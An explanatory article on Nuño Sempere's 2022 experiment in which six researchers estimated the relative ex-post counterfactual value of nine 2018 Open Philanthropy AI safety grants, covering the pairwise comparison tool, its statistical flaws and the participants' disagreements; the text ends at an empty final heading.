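# Nuño Sempere's 2022 experiment in estimating the relative value of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants

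## Background: valuing research by comparing pairs, 2021 to early 2022

In September 2022 Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), published an experiment in which six researchers estimated how valuable nine AI safety grants had been relative to one another. AI safety is technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, had made the grants in 2018. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). QURI is a small nonprofit, run by Ozzie Gooen, that studies forecasting and builds software for it. According to its *About* page, QURI was founded in 2019 and Sempere joined in 2020. Sempere's critics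 mostly responded on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

### From a unit of value to ratios

A funder working on lead poisoning can measure the lead in people's blood before and after its work. AI safety grants aim to make a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can measure afterwards how much one grant changed the probability. Coefficient Giving, using bioterrorism as its example, says it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" when the ultimate goal is this hard to measure, so it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking.

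Sempere first tried to value research with a unit he made up, the "Quality Adjusted Research Paper". In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Sempere (2020) used it to rate Gooen's online posts. A particularly valuable paper, such as Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counted as one unit, a very good blog post as a hundredth of a unit, and a paper that founds a field as a thousand units or more. He called the unit arbitrary but convenient, because he could compare each post with a fixed point and move up or down the scale in steps of ten.

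A year later, Sempere had turned to ratios. His November 2021 post, *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, introduced a web application called the utility function extractor. He wrote that a standard unit "can be messy", and that people only need to compare items in pairs and state how many times as valuable one is as the other. His main argument was that comparing many pairs exposes contradictions in a person's answers. Someone who compares everything with one fixed item may give different answers when that item changes, and never find out.

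Ratios may also stay the same when an estimator's view of what matters changes, a point that Sempere (2022) credits to Gooen in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. If an estimator decides that the future is ten times as large as previously thought, the value of every grant that protects the future goes up tenfold, and the ratios between those grants do not change. This works only when the change scales the value of every item by the same factor. An estimator who starts to care about animals will have to redo any ratio between a grant for animals and a grant for people.

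### How the extractor works

The application shows the user two items, and the user estimates how much more valuable the first is than the second. Each answer puts the two items in order and records the ratio of their values. The application chooses the pairs using merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm. Merge sort repeatedly splits a list in half until every piece holds one item, then joins the pieces in order by comparing the items at the front of each. Fifteen items form 105 possible pairs, but merge sort can order them with at most 45 comparisons.

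Merge sort skips any comparison whose answer already follows from the order so far. A user who has put A above B and B above C is therefore never asked to compare A and C, so circular rankings cannot arise. The ratios can still be inconsistent. A scale for fifteen items needs fourteen ratios, and most users will give more than twice that many, so the extra ratios can contradict the rest. In Sempere's own demonstration, the user valued a blog post about coal seam fires at about 50 times a forum comment, and a review of longtermist organisations at 100 times the blog post. Those ratios make the review worth about 5,000 comments, but the user had put it at about 1,000 when comparing the two directly.

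The program settles such clashes by averaging. It picks a reference item, gives it the value 1, and looks for every "monotonic path" from another item to the reference, meaning a chain of answers that only goes down the ranking or only goes up. It multiplies the ratios along each path and takes the geometric mean of the products. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, works through a case with three paths from an item B to the reference A:

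- B is 3 times X, X is 2 times Y, and Y is 10 times A, so B is worth 60 A.
- B is 5 times N, and N is 4 times A, so B is worth 20 A.
- B is 25 times A by direct comparison.

The geometric mean is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. An ordinary average would give 35, but if the question is reversed to what A is worth in units of B, the ordinary average of 1/60, 1/20 and 1/25 is about 1/28 rather than 1/35. The geometric mean gives 31 in one direction and 1/31 in the other.

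The method has weaknesses. It weights every path equally, so a chain of three guesses counts as much as one direct answer, even though each guess adds its own error. Sempere notes in *Utility Tools*, the documentation of his code, that some items also have many more paths than others. Finally, a geometric mean requires positive numbers, so the 2021 version assumed that all research does some good. That assumption is reasonable for blog posts but riskier for grants.

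### The trial of March 2022

Six researchers then tried the tool: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Gooen himself. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of writing. They ranged from a comment about setting up a charity and a wiki stub, through forum posts and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. At least seven had already been examples on Sempere's 2020 scale. The paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* was the reference item, with a value of 1.

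Sempere expected the answers to agree well enough that the group's average could serve as a "ground truth" and define a unit of research value. Under his plan, forecasters could then predict how the group would rate a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly.

The six participants ranked the items similarly, with a few exceptions. One was a forum post by Zhang, which he ranked much higher than the others did. He rated another of his own posts lower than most did, so bias toward his own work is a weak explanation. But a funder can use a ranking only to decide what to pay for first. Deciding whether one project deserves as much money as ten others requires the ratios between their values, and the participants' ratios differed widely. The gap between the least and most valuable items was 5.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 126,000) for Moorhouse and 12.6 (a factor of about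 four trillion) for Leech. The average was 7.6.

Individual answers also differed. Leech judged Shannon's paper to be worth 10 times as much as *Superintelligence*, while Sevilla judged it to be worth 1,000 times as much. Leech's figure comes from *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022), a later reanalysis of the data that prints some of Leech's 36 answers.

Each researcher's own comparisons were also sometimes inconsistent. Yagudin rated one item as twice as valuable as a second, the second as 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third as twice as valuable as a fourth. Together, these ratings imply that the first item was worth 400 times the fourth, but Yagudin's direct comparison of the two gave 33. Leech had taken particular care to be consistent, and Sempere judged that on the whole he was, but two ways of calculating the relative value of the same pair of items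 from his comparisons gave 10 and 50,000.

On the EA Forum, Hauke Hillebrandt asked whether such wide scales were believable and pointed to an essay arguing that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10 to 100 at most. A commenter signing as Gavin, almost certainly Leech, since he writes as one of the participants, thought a range of eleven orders of magnitude was easy to justify. He argued that the wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, that its subject mattered over 1,000 times less, and that it made 1,000 times fewer new points. The two claims are compatible because the essay is about expected good per dollar, and a wiki stub costs almost nothing to write, while a book takes years.

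Some of the spread is also harmless. If one person thinks a forum comment is worth a millionth of a good paper and another thinks a billionth, their scales differ by three orders of magnitude, but funders don't need to care about the difference. The spread does matter when the scales are combined with a geometric mean, which averages logarithms and so gives the most influence to the person with the widest scale. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, suggested standardising each person's scores to even out their influence. Sempere replied that for the next version he was converting each person's answers into shares of the total value of all the items, which serves the same purpose.

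### What "value" meant

Part of the disagreement came from the question, because the application let users decide what "value" meant. Sempere found that this confused some participants. He had at least three candidate definitions.

The total value of Shannon's paper is everything good that has come of it. Its counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with a world in which Shannon had not written it. If someone else would have worked out information theory five years later, the paper gets credit only for those five years. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result among everyone who contributed. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. The choice of measure matters a good deal for grants. If two funders share the cost of a project that either would have paid for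 alone, neither grant has any counterfactual value, since the project would have gone ahead without it, but the Shapley value gives each funder half the credit.

Sempere chose counterfactual value for the grants experiment because he considered estimating Shapley values "a headache". He also asked for ex-post estimates, which are made with knowledge of the results. Ex-ante estimates would have required judging how good each grant looked when Open Philanthropy made it, which is hard to do honestly once the results are known.

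The quantity is hard to judge even when it is clearly defined. Just after spending an hour or two on the task, Zhang commented on the March post that he had very little intuition for the ex-post counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply. He thought most of the impact came from a few specific chains of events, such as a funder making a better or worse decision because of a report, or certain people joining the movement because of a blog post. Someone who has not checked whether those events happened is guessing. He added that this might just be an excuse for his own poor orderings. His objection is still the most serious one anyone raised to the trial, because better software would not address it. Evaluators would need to research each item, which they cannot do in a few minutes per item.

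### Distributions and a second round

Sempere doubted that either a single researcher's opinion or the group's average was a good best guess. One could see the exercise as a way of reducing noise, because each person knows something and averaging cancels their individual errors, or as "garbage in, garbage out", because averaging leaves in place any error that all six share. He wanted better ways of eliciting and combining answers before anyone built a forecasting system on them. He also guessed that the movement's funders were as inconsistent as the researchers, though the trial had not tested any funder's decisions.

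One change was to the form of the answers. In 2021 he had left out uncertainty because it would have complicated the programming. By the spring of 2022 QURI's own language for estimates, Squiggle, was far enough along to handle it, and he altered the extractor to accept ranges as well as single numbers. In Squiggle "a to b" stands for a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, with a 90% chance of lying between a and b. The reference page Squiggle's *Dist* makes a the 5th percentile and b the 95th. The rest follows:

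- The median is √(ab), the geometric midpoint of the range.
- The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(b/a) / 3.29. (In a bell curve 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, and 3.29 is twice that.)
- The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so it always lies above the median.

For "10 to 100" the median is 31.6, σ is 0.70 and the mean is 40.4. The gap between mean and median grows quickly as the range widens. "1 to 1000" has the same median, but its mean is about 287 because the small chance of a very large value raises it. Two people who agree on the median can therefore give ranges whose mean ratios differ sevenfold, just because one is less sure. The notation also doesn't allow zero or negative numbers, so an estimator who suspects that a grant did harm has to write the estimate some other way.

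The other change was to let participants discuss their estimates. Sempere sketched a procedure modelled on the Delphi method, in which a panel of forecasters revise their estimates over several rounds. Participants would first estimate alone, then adjust their numbers to make them more consistent, and then share and defend them. He also considered having one person think hard about all the projects instead.

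The commenter Gavin similarly wanted people to discuss the items on which they differed most and then make a second set of estimates, which he expected to be closer to a consensus. He reasoned that nobody can come up with all the relevant facts alone, and that a large gap between two estimates often means one person knows something the other does not, for instance that few buyers of a famous book ever read it. He also warned that discussion helps less to the extent that some participants are more persuasive, more easily swayed or of higher status than others. Another reader, So-Low Growth, cited research on how reviewers score scientific proposals, which found that people who see each other's views can give more weight to criticism than to praise, making funding more cautious. In response, Gavin suggested keeping the first estimates, because the distance between a person's first and second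 numbers would give some idea of how fragile the first had been. Sempere designed the September experiment along these lines, with separate estimates, an hour of discussion and then new estimates.

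## How the September 2022 experiment was run

### The nine grants

Sempere used every grant of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI. By 2022 people knew something about how they had turned out. The nine grants came to about $4.1 million, and more than half of that went to the first two on this list:

- UC Berkeley, $1,145,000: research on AI safety.
- The Open Phil AI Fellowship's 2018 class, $1,135,000: PhD funding for seven machine learning researchers, selected from more than 180 applicants.
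- Ought, $525,000: a new organisation that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought*, planned to study how machine learning could help people deliberate.
- University of Oxford, $429,770: research on the global politics of AI under Allan Dafoe, whose work Open Philanthropy had already supported at Yale. Sempere and the participants called this group GovAI.
- Wilson Center, $400,000: seminars on AI policy, which Open Philanthropy hoped would inform decisions in Washington.
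- Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, about $159,000: two years of scholarships, part of an effort by Open Philanthropy to bring early-career researchers into technical AI safety.
- Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), $150,000: stipends with which Open Philanthropy and MIRI wanted to help programmers leave their jobs and move into AI safety.
- AI Impacts, $100,000: two years of work on strategic questions about AI risk, renewing support that Open Philanthropy gave in 2016.
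- Stanford University, $100,000: research by Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr on machine learning security, which Open Philanthropy describes as probing the worst-case performance of trained models.

Sempere's post lists only eight of these, leaving out the scholarships, but the participants compared all nine. The scholarships are listed at $159,000 among the items he loaded into the extractor, in his update to the project's code, *feat: Add utility tools*.

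The size of the fellowship grant is also uncertain. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,135,000, as Sempere does, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,245,000. The funder called its figure an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates could change, so it probably revised the number at some point. The difference does not affect the participants' answers, because they estimated each grant's total value, not its value per dollar. With the higher figure, the fellowship's value per dollar is about 9% lower.

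### The participants and their briefing

Sempere invited friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. He also wanted people who were already familiar with Open Philanthropy's grants, because anyone else would have had to spend too long on research. Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen and Jaime Sevilla had taken part in March. The two newcomers were Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, and an anonymous participant. Choosing people who knew the grants partly addresses Zhang's worry that evaluators were guessing, but it also meant drawing them from one small circle, whose members probably share some mistaken beliefs.

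To save more time, Sempere wrote a briefing that summarised the grants, and he linked each grant in the extractor to its summary. Some participants complained that the summaries contained opinions, though they said they had mostly relied on the linked sources. Others found the opinions useful. Sempere conceded that the briefing was "suboptimal" and might have anchored participants by pulling their estimates towards his own. But he was not very worried, because he had written it in good faith. He also argued that anchoring may not matter if the result is accurate, just as nobody minds when forecasters anchor on a base rate (how often similar events have happened before).

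Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had commented on a draft, disagreed with Sempere's defense of the briefing on the EA Forum. Lifland wrote that he would want forecasters to find their own base rate rather than anchor on one he had given them. He added that Sempere naturally thought the participants were anchoring on something accurate, since the opinions were Sempere's own. Sempere replied that he disagreed most with another of Lifland's criticisms, and he did not defend the briefing further.

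Lifland has the stronger argument. Other people can't check an opinion about whether a grant went well by counting cases, as they can with a base rate. Six people who read the same opinions may also make the same error, and averaging their estimates would not remove it. Nobody can tell how large the effect was, because every participant received the briefing. Sempere's own proposal for a future experiment would solve most of the problem. Participants would make their estimates after reading a summary that was as factual as possible, and could then read a separate, more opinionated summary and adjust their numbers.

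### What they had to estimate

Sempere asked the participants to estimate the "probability distribution of the relative ex-post counterfactual values" of the grants. He had a reason for each part of this phrase.

The estimates were relative because Sempere had no absolute unit that everyone could use, such as percentage points of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). He chose ex-post and counterfactual values because they were easier to judge than the alternatives, and he pointed out that dividing a grant's counterfactual value by its known cost would give its cost-effectiveness.

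Sempere also asked participants to value the grants rather than the projects they funded. A grant to a good project might have had little value if the project could have found money elsewhere. Any value it did have might have come from the influence Open Philanthropy gained, or from helping a new field get started. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was giving Ought money at the same time as Open Philanthropy, and the two grants together were supposed to let Ought hire up to three people. To value Open Philanthropy's grant, a participant would have to judge what Ought could have done with Christiano's money alone, and whether another donor would have made up the difference.

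Sempere admitted that his instructions did not make clear whether participants should account for what the money could have achieved elsewhere. He wanted them to ignore it, so that a grant with no effect on the world would score zero. A participant who subtracted the value of the next best use of the money would have given the same grant a negative score.

Sempere also could not remember making clear whether participants should estimate actual or expected values. Suppose a grant had a one in five chance of being worth 100 units and was otherwise worthless. A participant confident of those odds could give a narrow range around its expected value of 20, but should give a range from 0 to 100 for its actual value. Sempere suspected that some participants had estimated expected values, because many of their ranges were narrow.

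### The stages

By Sempere's account each participant spent two to three hours on the experiment, in five stages:

1. Reading about the grants and the instructions took 10 to 30 minutes.
2. Estimating the grants by two methods, the extractor and a "hierarchical tree", took 20 to 40 minutes.
3. Looking at both sets of results and giving a first best guess took 5 to 30 minutes.
4. Discussing the grants as a group took an hour.
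5. Giving a new best guess took another 5 to 30 minutes.

In the second stage, participants had only about a minute for each judgment, because the extractor alone can require up to 21 comparisons for nine items and the tree required further ratios.

### One participant's comparisons

Sempere published one participant's extractor answers with the code. The participant made 20 of the 36 possible comparisons between the nine grants, although eight would have been enough to place them all on one scale. For each comparison, the participant gave a range and a short reason.

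The participant estimated that the Oxford grant was worth 20 to 100 times as much as the AI Impacts grant, with a median of about 45. The participant also put the fellowship at 10 to 20 times the AI Impacts grant, and the Oxford grant at 20 to 50 times the fellowship. If the errors in those two answers are independent, they imply that the Oxford grant was worth about 250 to 790 times as much as the AI Impacts grant, with a median of 447. This indirect median is about ten times the direct one, and the two ranges do not overlap.

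The comparisons with Ought contain a similar contradiction. The participant rated both the fellowship and the Oxford grant at 100 to 1,000 times the value of Ought, which suggests that the two were about equally valuable. But when comparing them directly, the participant rated the Oxford grant at 20 to 50 times the value of the fellowship. Perhaps the participant used "100 to 1,000" just to mean "far more".

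Most of the reasons are one line long. The participant's only reason for preferring Ought to the Stanford grant was "At least Ought is trying", which they used again for Berkeley. In another comparison, the participant took the fact that the Wilson Center no longer seemed to be running its seminars as a sign that they had not been a great success. But Open Philanthropy had followed its 2018 grant with another $368,440 to continue the seminars for two years, so it at least thought they were worth keeping. An evaluator who spends a minute on each comparison can easily miss a follow-up grant.

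The software also caused problems. To rank the grants, it had to turn each range into one number, and it used the mean. It scored "100 to 1000" as 404. The same range appears elsewhere in the data as a reciprocal, 1/(0.001 to 0.01), which the software scored as 247.5. It had taken the mean of the small fraction, about 0.00404, and then inverted it, which gives a different result from inverting the values first and then taking the mean. The two scores differ by a factor of 1.6. For a range of "1 to 1000", they would differ by a factor of 82.

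Using the mean could reverse the participant's opinion. When comparing Ought with MIRI's retraining programme, the participant wrote that the potential new hires were worth more than Ought's research, and put Ought at 0.1 to 5 times the value of the MIRI grant. The median of that range is 0.71, which agrees with the written reason, but the program used the mean, 1.43, and so ranked Ought higher.

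The same thing happened at the top of the ranking. The participant thought the scholarships were worth 0.01 to 10 times the Oxford grant. At the median of that range, Oxford was about three times as valuable as the scholarships, but at the mean, the scholarships were worth 2.9 times as much as Oxford, so the program ranked them first among all nine grants. If the participant had stated the same belief in reverse, with Oxford worth 0.1 to 100 times the scholarships, the mean would have been about 29 and Oxford would have come first. When a range is this wide, the mean of the ratio favours whichever grant is in the numerator.

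An early version of Sempere's code took nearly two hours to combine this one participant's ranges, and spent most of that time on the 5,243 paths it found for the scholarships. It put their mean at about 1.5 million, with a 90% interval of only 8 to 330,000. That version pooled the ratios to all the other grants instead of choosing a single reference, so the mean is not a usable estimate of value. It is an example of how a few paths with enormous products can push a mean above the top of its interval.

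### Ranges or single numbers

A commenter on the EA Forum thought that Sempere should have asked for a single number, the expected value of each grant. In the commenter's view, ranges made the work harder for participants, the person analysing the data and readers, and the commenter had mostly looked at the point estimates anyway. The commenter also found it unclear what the ranges meant, because the value of a safety grant is largely a change in the probability of a catastrophe, so a range of values is a probability distribution over a probability. For example, someone who thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being relevant could either multiply the whole range by 0.2 or give a much wider range with most of the probability near zero.

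Sempere replied that either could be right, depending on the question. A mixture of the two possibilities describes the grant's impact, and the mean of that mixture is its expected value. This answer is sound in principle, but it does not help much with the data he had already collected, because he had not told participants whether to give the mixture or its mean.

He also defended ranges more generally. He said they can expose disagreements that single numbers hide, are easier to combine properly, and let a funder calculate how much learning more would improve a decision. The commenter agreed that ranges are sometimes worth the trouble and suggested a compromise in which people, before a grant is made, would give a range for the single number they expect to assign to it afterwards, so that it was clear what the range described. Sempere answered that this also works if the later assessment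 is a range, since there are standard ways to score how far one distribution is from another. He allowed that point estimates might have been better for this experiment but maintained that the movement should aim for distributions.

The published comparisons mostly support the commenter's view. A participant who had to give one number for Ought and MIRI would have had to decide which was more valuable, and the program could not have reversed the answer. A participant, possibly the same one, admitted to having little intuition for how several lognormals would compare once the software had combined them. But single numbers would not have made people consistent, because the tenfold contradiction over AI Impacts and Oxford is just as large in the medians alone.

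### Grants that may have done harm

The March trial had assumed that every item did some good. Sempere kept the geometric mean for the grants and, as he admitted, did not consider that some estimates could be negative. But participants could enter negative values, because he had changed the extractor after that trial to accept several kinds of distribution, including the normal, which can extend below zero.

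The geometric mean doesn't work when some values are negative. If one path gives a grant 10 times the value of the reference and another gives −10 times, the product is −100, which has no real square root. If both paths give −10, the product is 100 and the geometric mean is +10, so a harmful grant looks beneficial. Ratios are also confusing when a grant is compared with a harmful one, because a grant worth 10 times as much as a harmful grant is 10 times as harmful.

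Sempere wrote that this "wrought havoc" on the combined estimates, especially where the same grant came out positive on some paths and negative on others. In his code's documentation, he warns that averaging the means of the paths may be impossible in such cases, because it can require taking a root of a negative number, and suggests combining their full distributions instead. That avoids the root but doesn't make the original comparisons any easier. One participant wrote on the EA Forum that eliciting comparisons with items that might be negative had gone really poorly, and that the calculations they had tried in Squiggle clearly weren't very accurate.

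### The tree, the discussion and the final estimates

For the second method, Sempere sorted the grants into categories and chose a reference grant for each. Participants compared the other grants in each category with its reference grant, then compared the reference grants with one larger item, "one year of Paul Christiano's work". These comparisons form a tree in which each grant has only one route to the top. This makes the method quicker than the extractor, but there are no extra comparisons to check the answers for consistency. If a participant misjudges a reference grant, the estimates for every grant below it will be wrong by the same undetected factor.

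A mistake about Christiano matters less, since it changes the value of all nine grants by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. It does matter for the last step, in which Sempere asked some participants how much a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk. One said 0.03 percentage points. By that estimate, a grant worth a tenth of a year of Christiano's work would have reduced existential risk by 0.003 percentage points. One participant said filling in the tree was painful.

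Sempere then showed participants their results from the two methods and asked for a best guess, which he rescaled so that each person's values added up to 100. The hour-long group discussion took place about a month after the first estimates. Sempere had delayed it partly because the two methods gave different results, and he said that next time he would hold the stages closer together. In the discussion, participants went through the grants one by one and explained their views where they disagreed.

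Afterwards they made their final estimates by dividing about 100 points among the grants. Some found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs. It also works better for grants that do harm, because points can be negative and adding them up doesn't require taking roots.

Four of the six participants completed every stage. Researcher 2 only read the notes of the discussion. Researcher 6 joined the discussion and used the extractor, but did not use the tree or give a first best guess. Participants also accidentally gave means for their first best guess and medians for their last, so an estimate could change between the rounds even if the participant's opinion of the grant did not.

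## What the estimates showed

### One person, two methods

Five of the six participants used both the extractor and the tree, so Sempere could check whether each person's answers were consistent. He compared the 90% intervals that the two methods produced for the same grant and was "very surprised" by how often they did not overlap.

Five participants and nine grants make 45 pairs of intervals, and 19 of those pairs did not overlap. Six of the 19 were Researcher 1's, five each were Researcher 3's and Researcher 4's, two were Researcher 2's and one was Researcher 5's. Sempere wrote in a heading that the estimates "did not tend to overlap", which is too strong because the other 26 pairs did.

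Still, 19 is a poor result. If a participant's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten, two intervals for the same grant will both contain it at least 80% of the time, and intervals that both contain it must overlap. At most one pair in five, or nine out of 45, should therefore fail to overlap. Even that is a worst case, in which the two methods never miss on the same grant. If the two estimates are equally wide and their errors are independent, only about 2% of pairs should fail, or roughly one in 45. This check doesn't require knowing what the grants were really worth, because when two intervals don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong.

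The count also misses some disagreements. For example, ranges of 1 to 100 and 90 to 1,000 aren't counted because they overlap, although their medians are 10 and 300. A participant can also pass the test by giving wide ranges, so Researcher 5's single failure may reflect caution more than consistency.

The Stanford grant caused the most trouble: four of the five participants gave it intervals that did not overlap. One possible reason is that a ratio is easy to enter upside down, and nothing in the tree would reveal the mistake. The online version of the tree has ranges already filled in, which may be only examples. They put the Stanford grant at 10 to 100 times the value of Ought, and Ought at 0.05 to 1.5 years of Paul Christiano's work. Multiplying the medians makes the Stanford grant worth almost nine years of Christiano's work and 17 times as much as the Oxford grant. That is hard to believe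 of a $100,000 grant that came last of nine in the one published set of extractor answers. If whoever entered the ranges meant that Ought was worth 10 to 100 times the Stanford grant, the Stanford grant's value falls by a factor of 1,000.

Some of the 19 failures may also come from the extractor's trouble with negative values. Those failures would still count against the method, but not against the participants.

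### One large grant and a long tail

In the first best guesses Sempere collected, Researcher 4 gave 71 of the 100 points to the Oxford grant and 21.2 to the scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. The other seven grants shared the remaining 7.8.

Researcher 4 rated the Oxford grant 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships, but only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar (about 16.5 points per $100,000, against about 13.3). The other seven grants cost about $3.6 million in total and came to about 0.2 points per $100,000, some 75 times less than Oxford. By these estimates, the two fairly small grants were far better uses of money than the other seven, but Oxford was only slightly better than the scholarships.

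Many participants likewise assigned most of the value to a single grant. Sempere compared the pattern, "though a bit flatter", to a power law or an 80/20 distribution, in which a fifth of the items hold four fifths of the value. Researcher 4 first guessed that two of the nine grants held 92% of the value, which is steeper than 80/20. There was also a group of grants that most participants considered close to worthless.

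A 100-point scale shows little of the differences within that group. By the medians of the participant whose extractor answers are public, the fellowship was worth about 630 times as much as the Stanford grant, and the Oxford grant about 32 times as much as the fellowship, which makes Oxford worth about 20,000 times as much as Stanford. If Oxford gets 100 points, Stanford should get 0.005. Someone dividing 100 points by hand will probably write 0 or 1 instead, and writing 1 changes the ratio by a factor of 200. In the March trial, participants' scales covered between five and thirteen orders of magnitude. A budget of points hides most of that spread, so some of the later agreement about the weak grants could be a result of the point format.

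This loss matters little for deciding what to fund next, since the worst grants are poor choices either way. It matters more for learning why they failed or whether they did harm. Participants disagreed about how far grants could have negative value, including the Oxford grant, which Researcher 4 had put first. One participant's final interval for it ran from −16 to 54. If that range describes a bell curve, the participant saw about a one in five chance that the grant had done more harm than good.

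### The final estimates

Sempere found the estimates that participants made after the discussion "fairly concordant". His example is the Oxford grant, for which the six final intervals were:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

Several of these go above 100, although the participants were dividing about 100 points. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a grant that turns out much better than expected can be worth more than 100 points even if the central estimates add up to 100.

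All six intervals overlap, as Sempere points out, but only between 48 and 54, and the two participants who set those limits disagreed a good deal. The one who gave −16 to 54 had a central estimate of about 19, if the range describes a bell curve, and saw only about a 9% chance that the grant was worth 48 or more. The one who gave 48 to 90 had a central estimate of about 66, if the range describes a lognormal, and saw about a 15% chance that it was worth 54 or less. The first thought the Oxford grant had produced about a fifth of the whole group's value and the second thought about two thirds, a difference that would change how a funder acted.

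The interval of 0.1 to 1,000 is almost no evidence of agreement, because it would overlap with nearly any positive estimate. Overlap is a weak test of agreement in general, since people can always pass it by giving wider intervals. It is more useful for finding contradictions, as in the comparison of the two methods, because two intervals that don't overlap cannot both be right. A better test of agreement would compare the participants' central estimates, or measure how much probability each person gives to the values that another considers likely.

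Sempere also notes that Researcher 5 gave 80% intervals instead of 90% ones. If he lists the intervals in order of researcher number, Researcher 5's is 23 to 233. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the 90% interval would be about 17 to 323, which doesn't change the range where all six intervals overlap. Under the same assumption about order, the interval from 48 to 90 belongs to Researcher 2, who had missed the discussion. The other five intervals overlap from 41 to 54, a range about twice as wide but still narrow.

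Sempere also thought the ranges were generally too narrow, with many spanning only a factor of ten. One participant said this was their main disagreement with the other evaluators. Both complaints can be true. Narrow ranges are reasonable if participants were estimating expected values, as some may have been, but the remaining gaps between people are then harder to explain by uncertainty about how the grants turned out.

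A reader on the EA Forum found two entries in the final table that cannot be right, both in the row for the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The first is the combined estimate's lower bound of −73, although no individual's lower bound was below −2.4. Each participant gave at most a 5% chance to values below −2.4, so if the combined estimate is a mixture of the six distributions, its 5th percentile cannot be lower than that. The second is Researcher 3's interval of 250 to 320 with a median of 35, which is impossible because a median must lie inside its own 90% interval. The reader also objected that 250 is too large for a scale that totals 100, but this objection is weaker because many of the Oxford intervals exceed 100. A lost decimal point could explain Researcher 3's interval, since a lognormal range of 2.5 to 320 has a median of 28.

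These errors affect any conclusions about the fellowship, which was one of the two most expensive of the nine grants, but not the comparison of the two methods or the intervals for the Oxford grant.

### What the agreement is worth

It is hard to tell how much closer the discussion brought participants' estimates, because the first table of best guesses lists means for five participants and the second lists medians for six. A participant who kept the same lognormal range of 0.1 to 1,000 throughout could appear to have cut an estimate by a factor of 50, from a mean of about 500 to a median of 10.

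Assuming the participants did move closer together, Sempere considers this "a weak and positive signal of accuracy". They may have agreed because they had learned the same facts, which would be a good sign. He cites a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann about two people who start with the same beliefs and update them rationally on different evidence. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. Rational people who share their opinions fully should therefore not "agree to disagree", and persistent disagreement suggests that someone is making a mistake or that they began with different assumptions.

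The theorem shows that rational people will agree under certain conditions, but people who agree may be neither rational nor right. Sempere accepts that social pressure or groupthink could also produce agreement. He adds that even deference can help, if the group correctly works out who knows most about each grant and follows that person. But a group of friends may just as easily follow whoever sounds most confident. Sempere's briefing may also have pulled all six in the same direction. Agreement is good evidence only if it is much more likely when the group is right than when it is wrong, and here there were good reasons to expect it in both cases.

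Sempere proposes asking a separate group, or one person with good judgment, to estimate the same grants independently, and then comparing the results. Researchers have run similar tests on grant review. In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels assess the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than simple averages of their reviewers' individual scores. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier and colleagues (2017) gave the same US National Institutes of Health applications to four panels of experienced reviewers. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. If the same thing happens with AI safety grants, a second group of six might have agreed just as closely after an hour's discussion,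 but on different numbers. Reviewers of medical proposals predict how research will go, while Sempere's participants were judging completed work and could look up what it had produced. Discussion may help more when there are facts to share, but only a second group would show whether it did.

One participant, who was sceptical of pairwise comparisons after taking part, attributed the convergence to common sense. They thought people had mostly moved points from one grant to another, with little reference to their answers to the paired questions. They had been very surprised by their own combined estimates from the earlier stage, and thought others had been too. This explanation fits the design of the experiment, because the final round didn't ask for any ratios. It also fits the 19 failures, because people whose two sets of results contradict each other can't follow both and have to fall back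 on a general impression of each grant. If the explanation is right, the final agreement isn't evidence for the extractor or the tree.

The problem of ranges also remained after the final round. The sceptical participant thought their point estimates and the intervals they had written in Squiggle did not match very well, and suspected that the lognormal's long upper tail was the cause.

Another participant called the results "clearly mediocre" and said the estimates were "all over the place" and wildly inconsistent, but thought much better work could build on them. The participant saw the experiment as a first prototype, and thought it was better to build several prototypes and see what fails than to spend a long time trying to get one right. Most of the group had never had to estimate the relative value of projects like these and had very little earlier work to learn from, so the participant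 considered everyone's numbers questionable, including their own.

The same participant wanted evaluators to have far more data. If a programme pays ten people to do research, there should ideally be a table of everything they produced, with comments from others in the field on how good it was. This would partly answer Linch Zhang's objection to the March trial. The participant also suggested asking people to predict what a council of evaluators would conclude, instead of asking how valuable they themselves thought each grant was. The answers should be much more uncertain, and perhaps more useful to readers. The participant remained "very bullish" on relative estimates, but thought that the inconsistency made further work harder than expected and more important.

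## What Sempere concluded, and what followed

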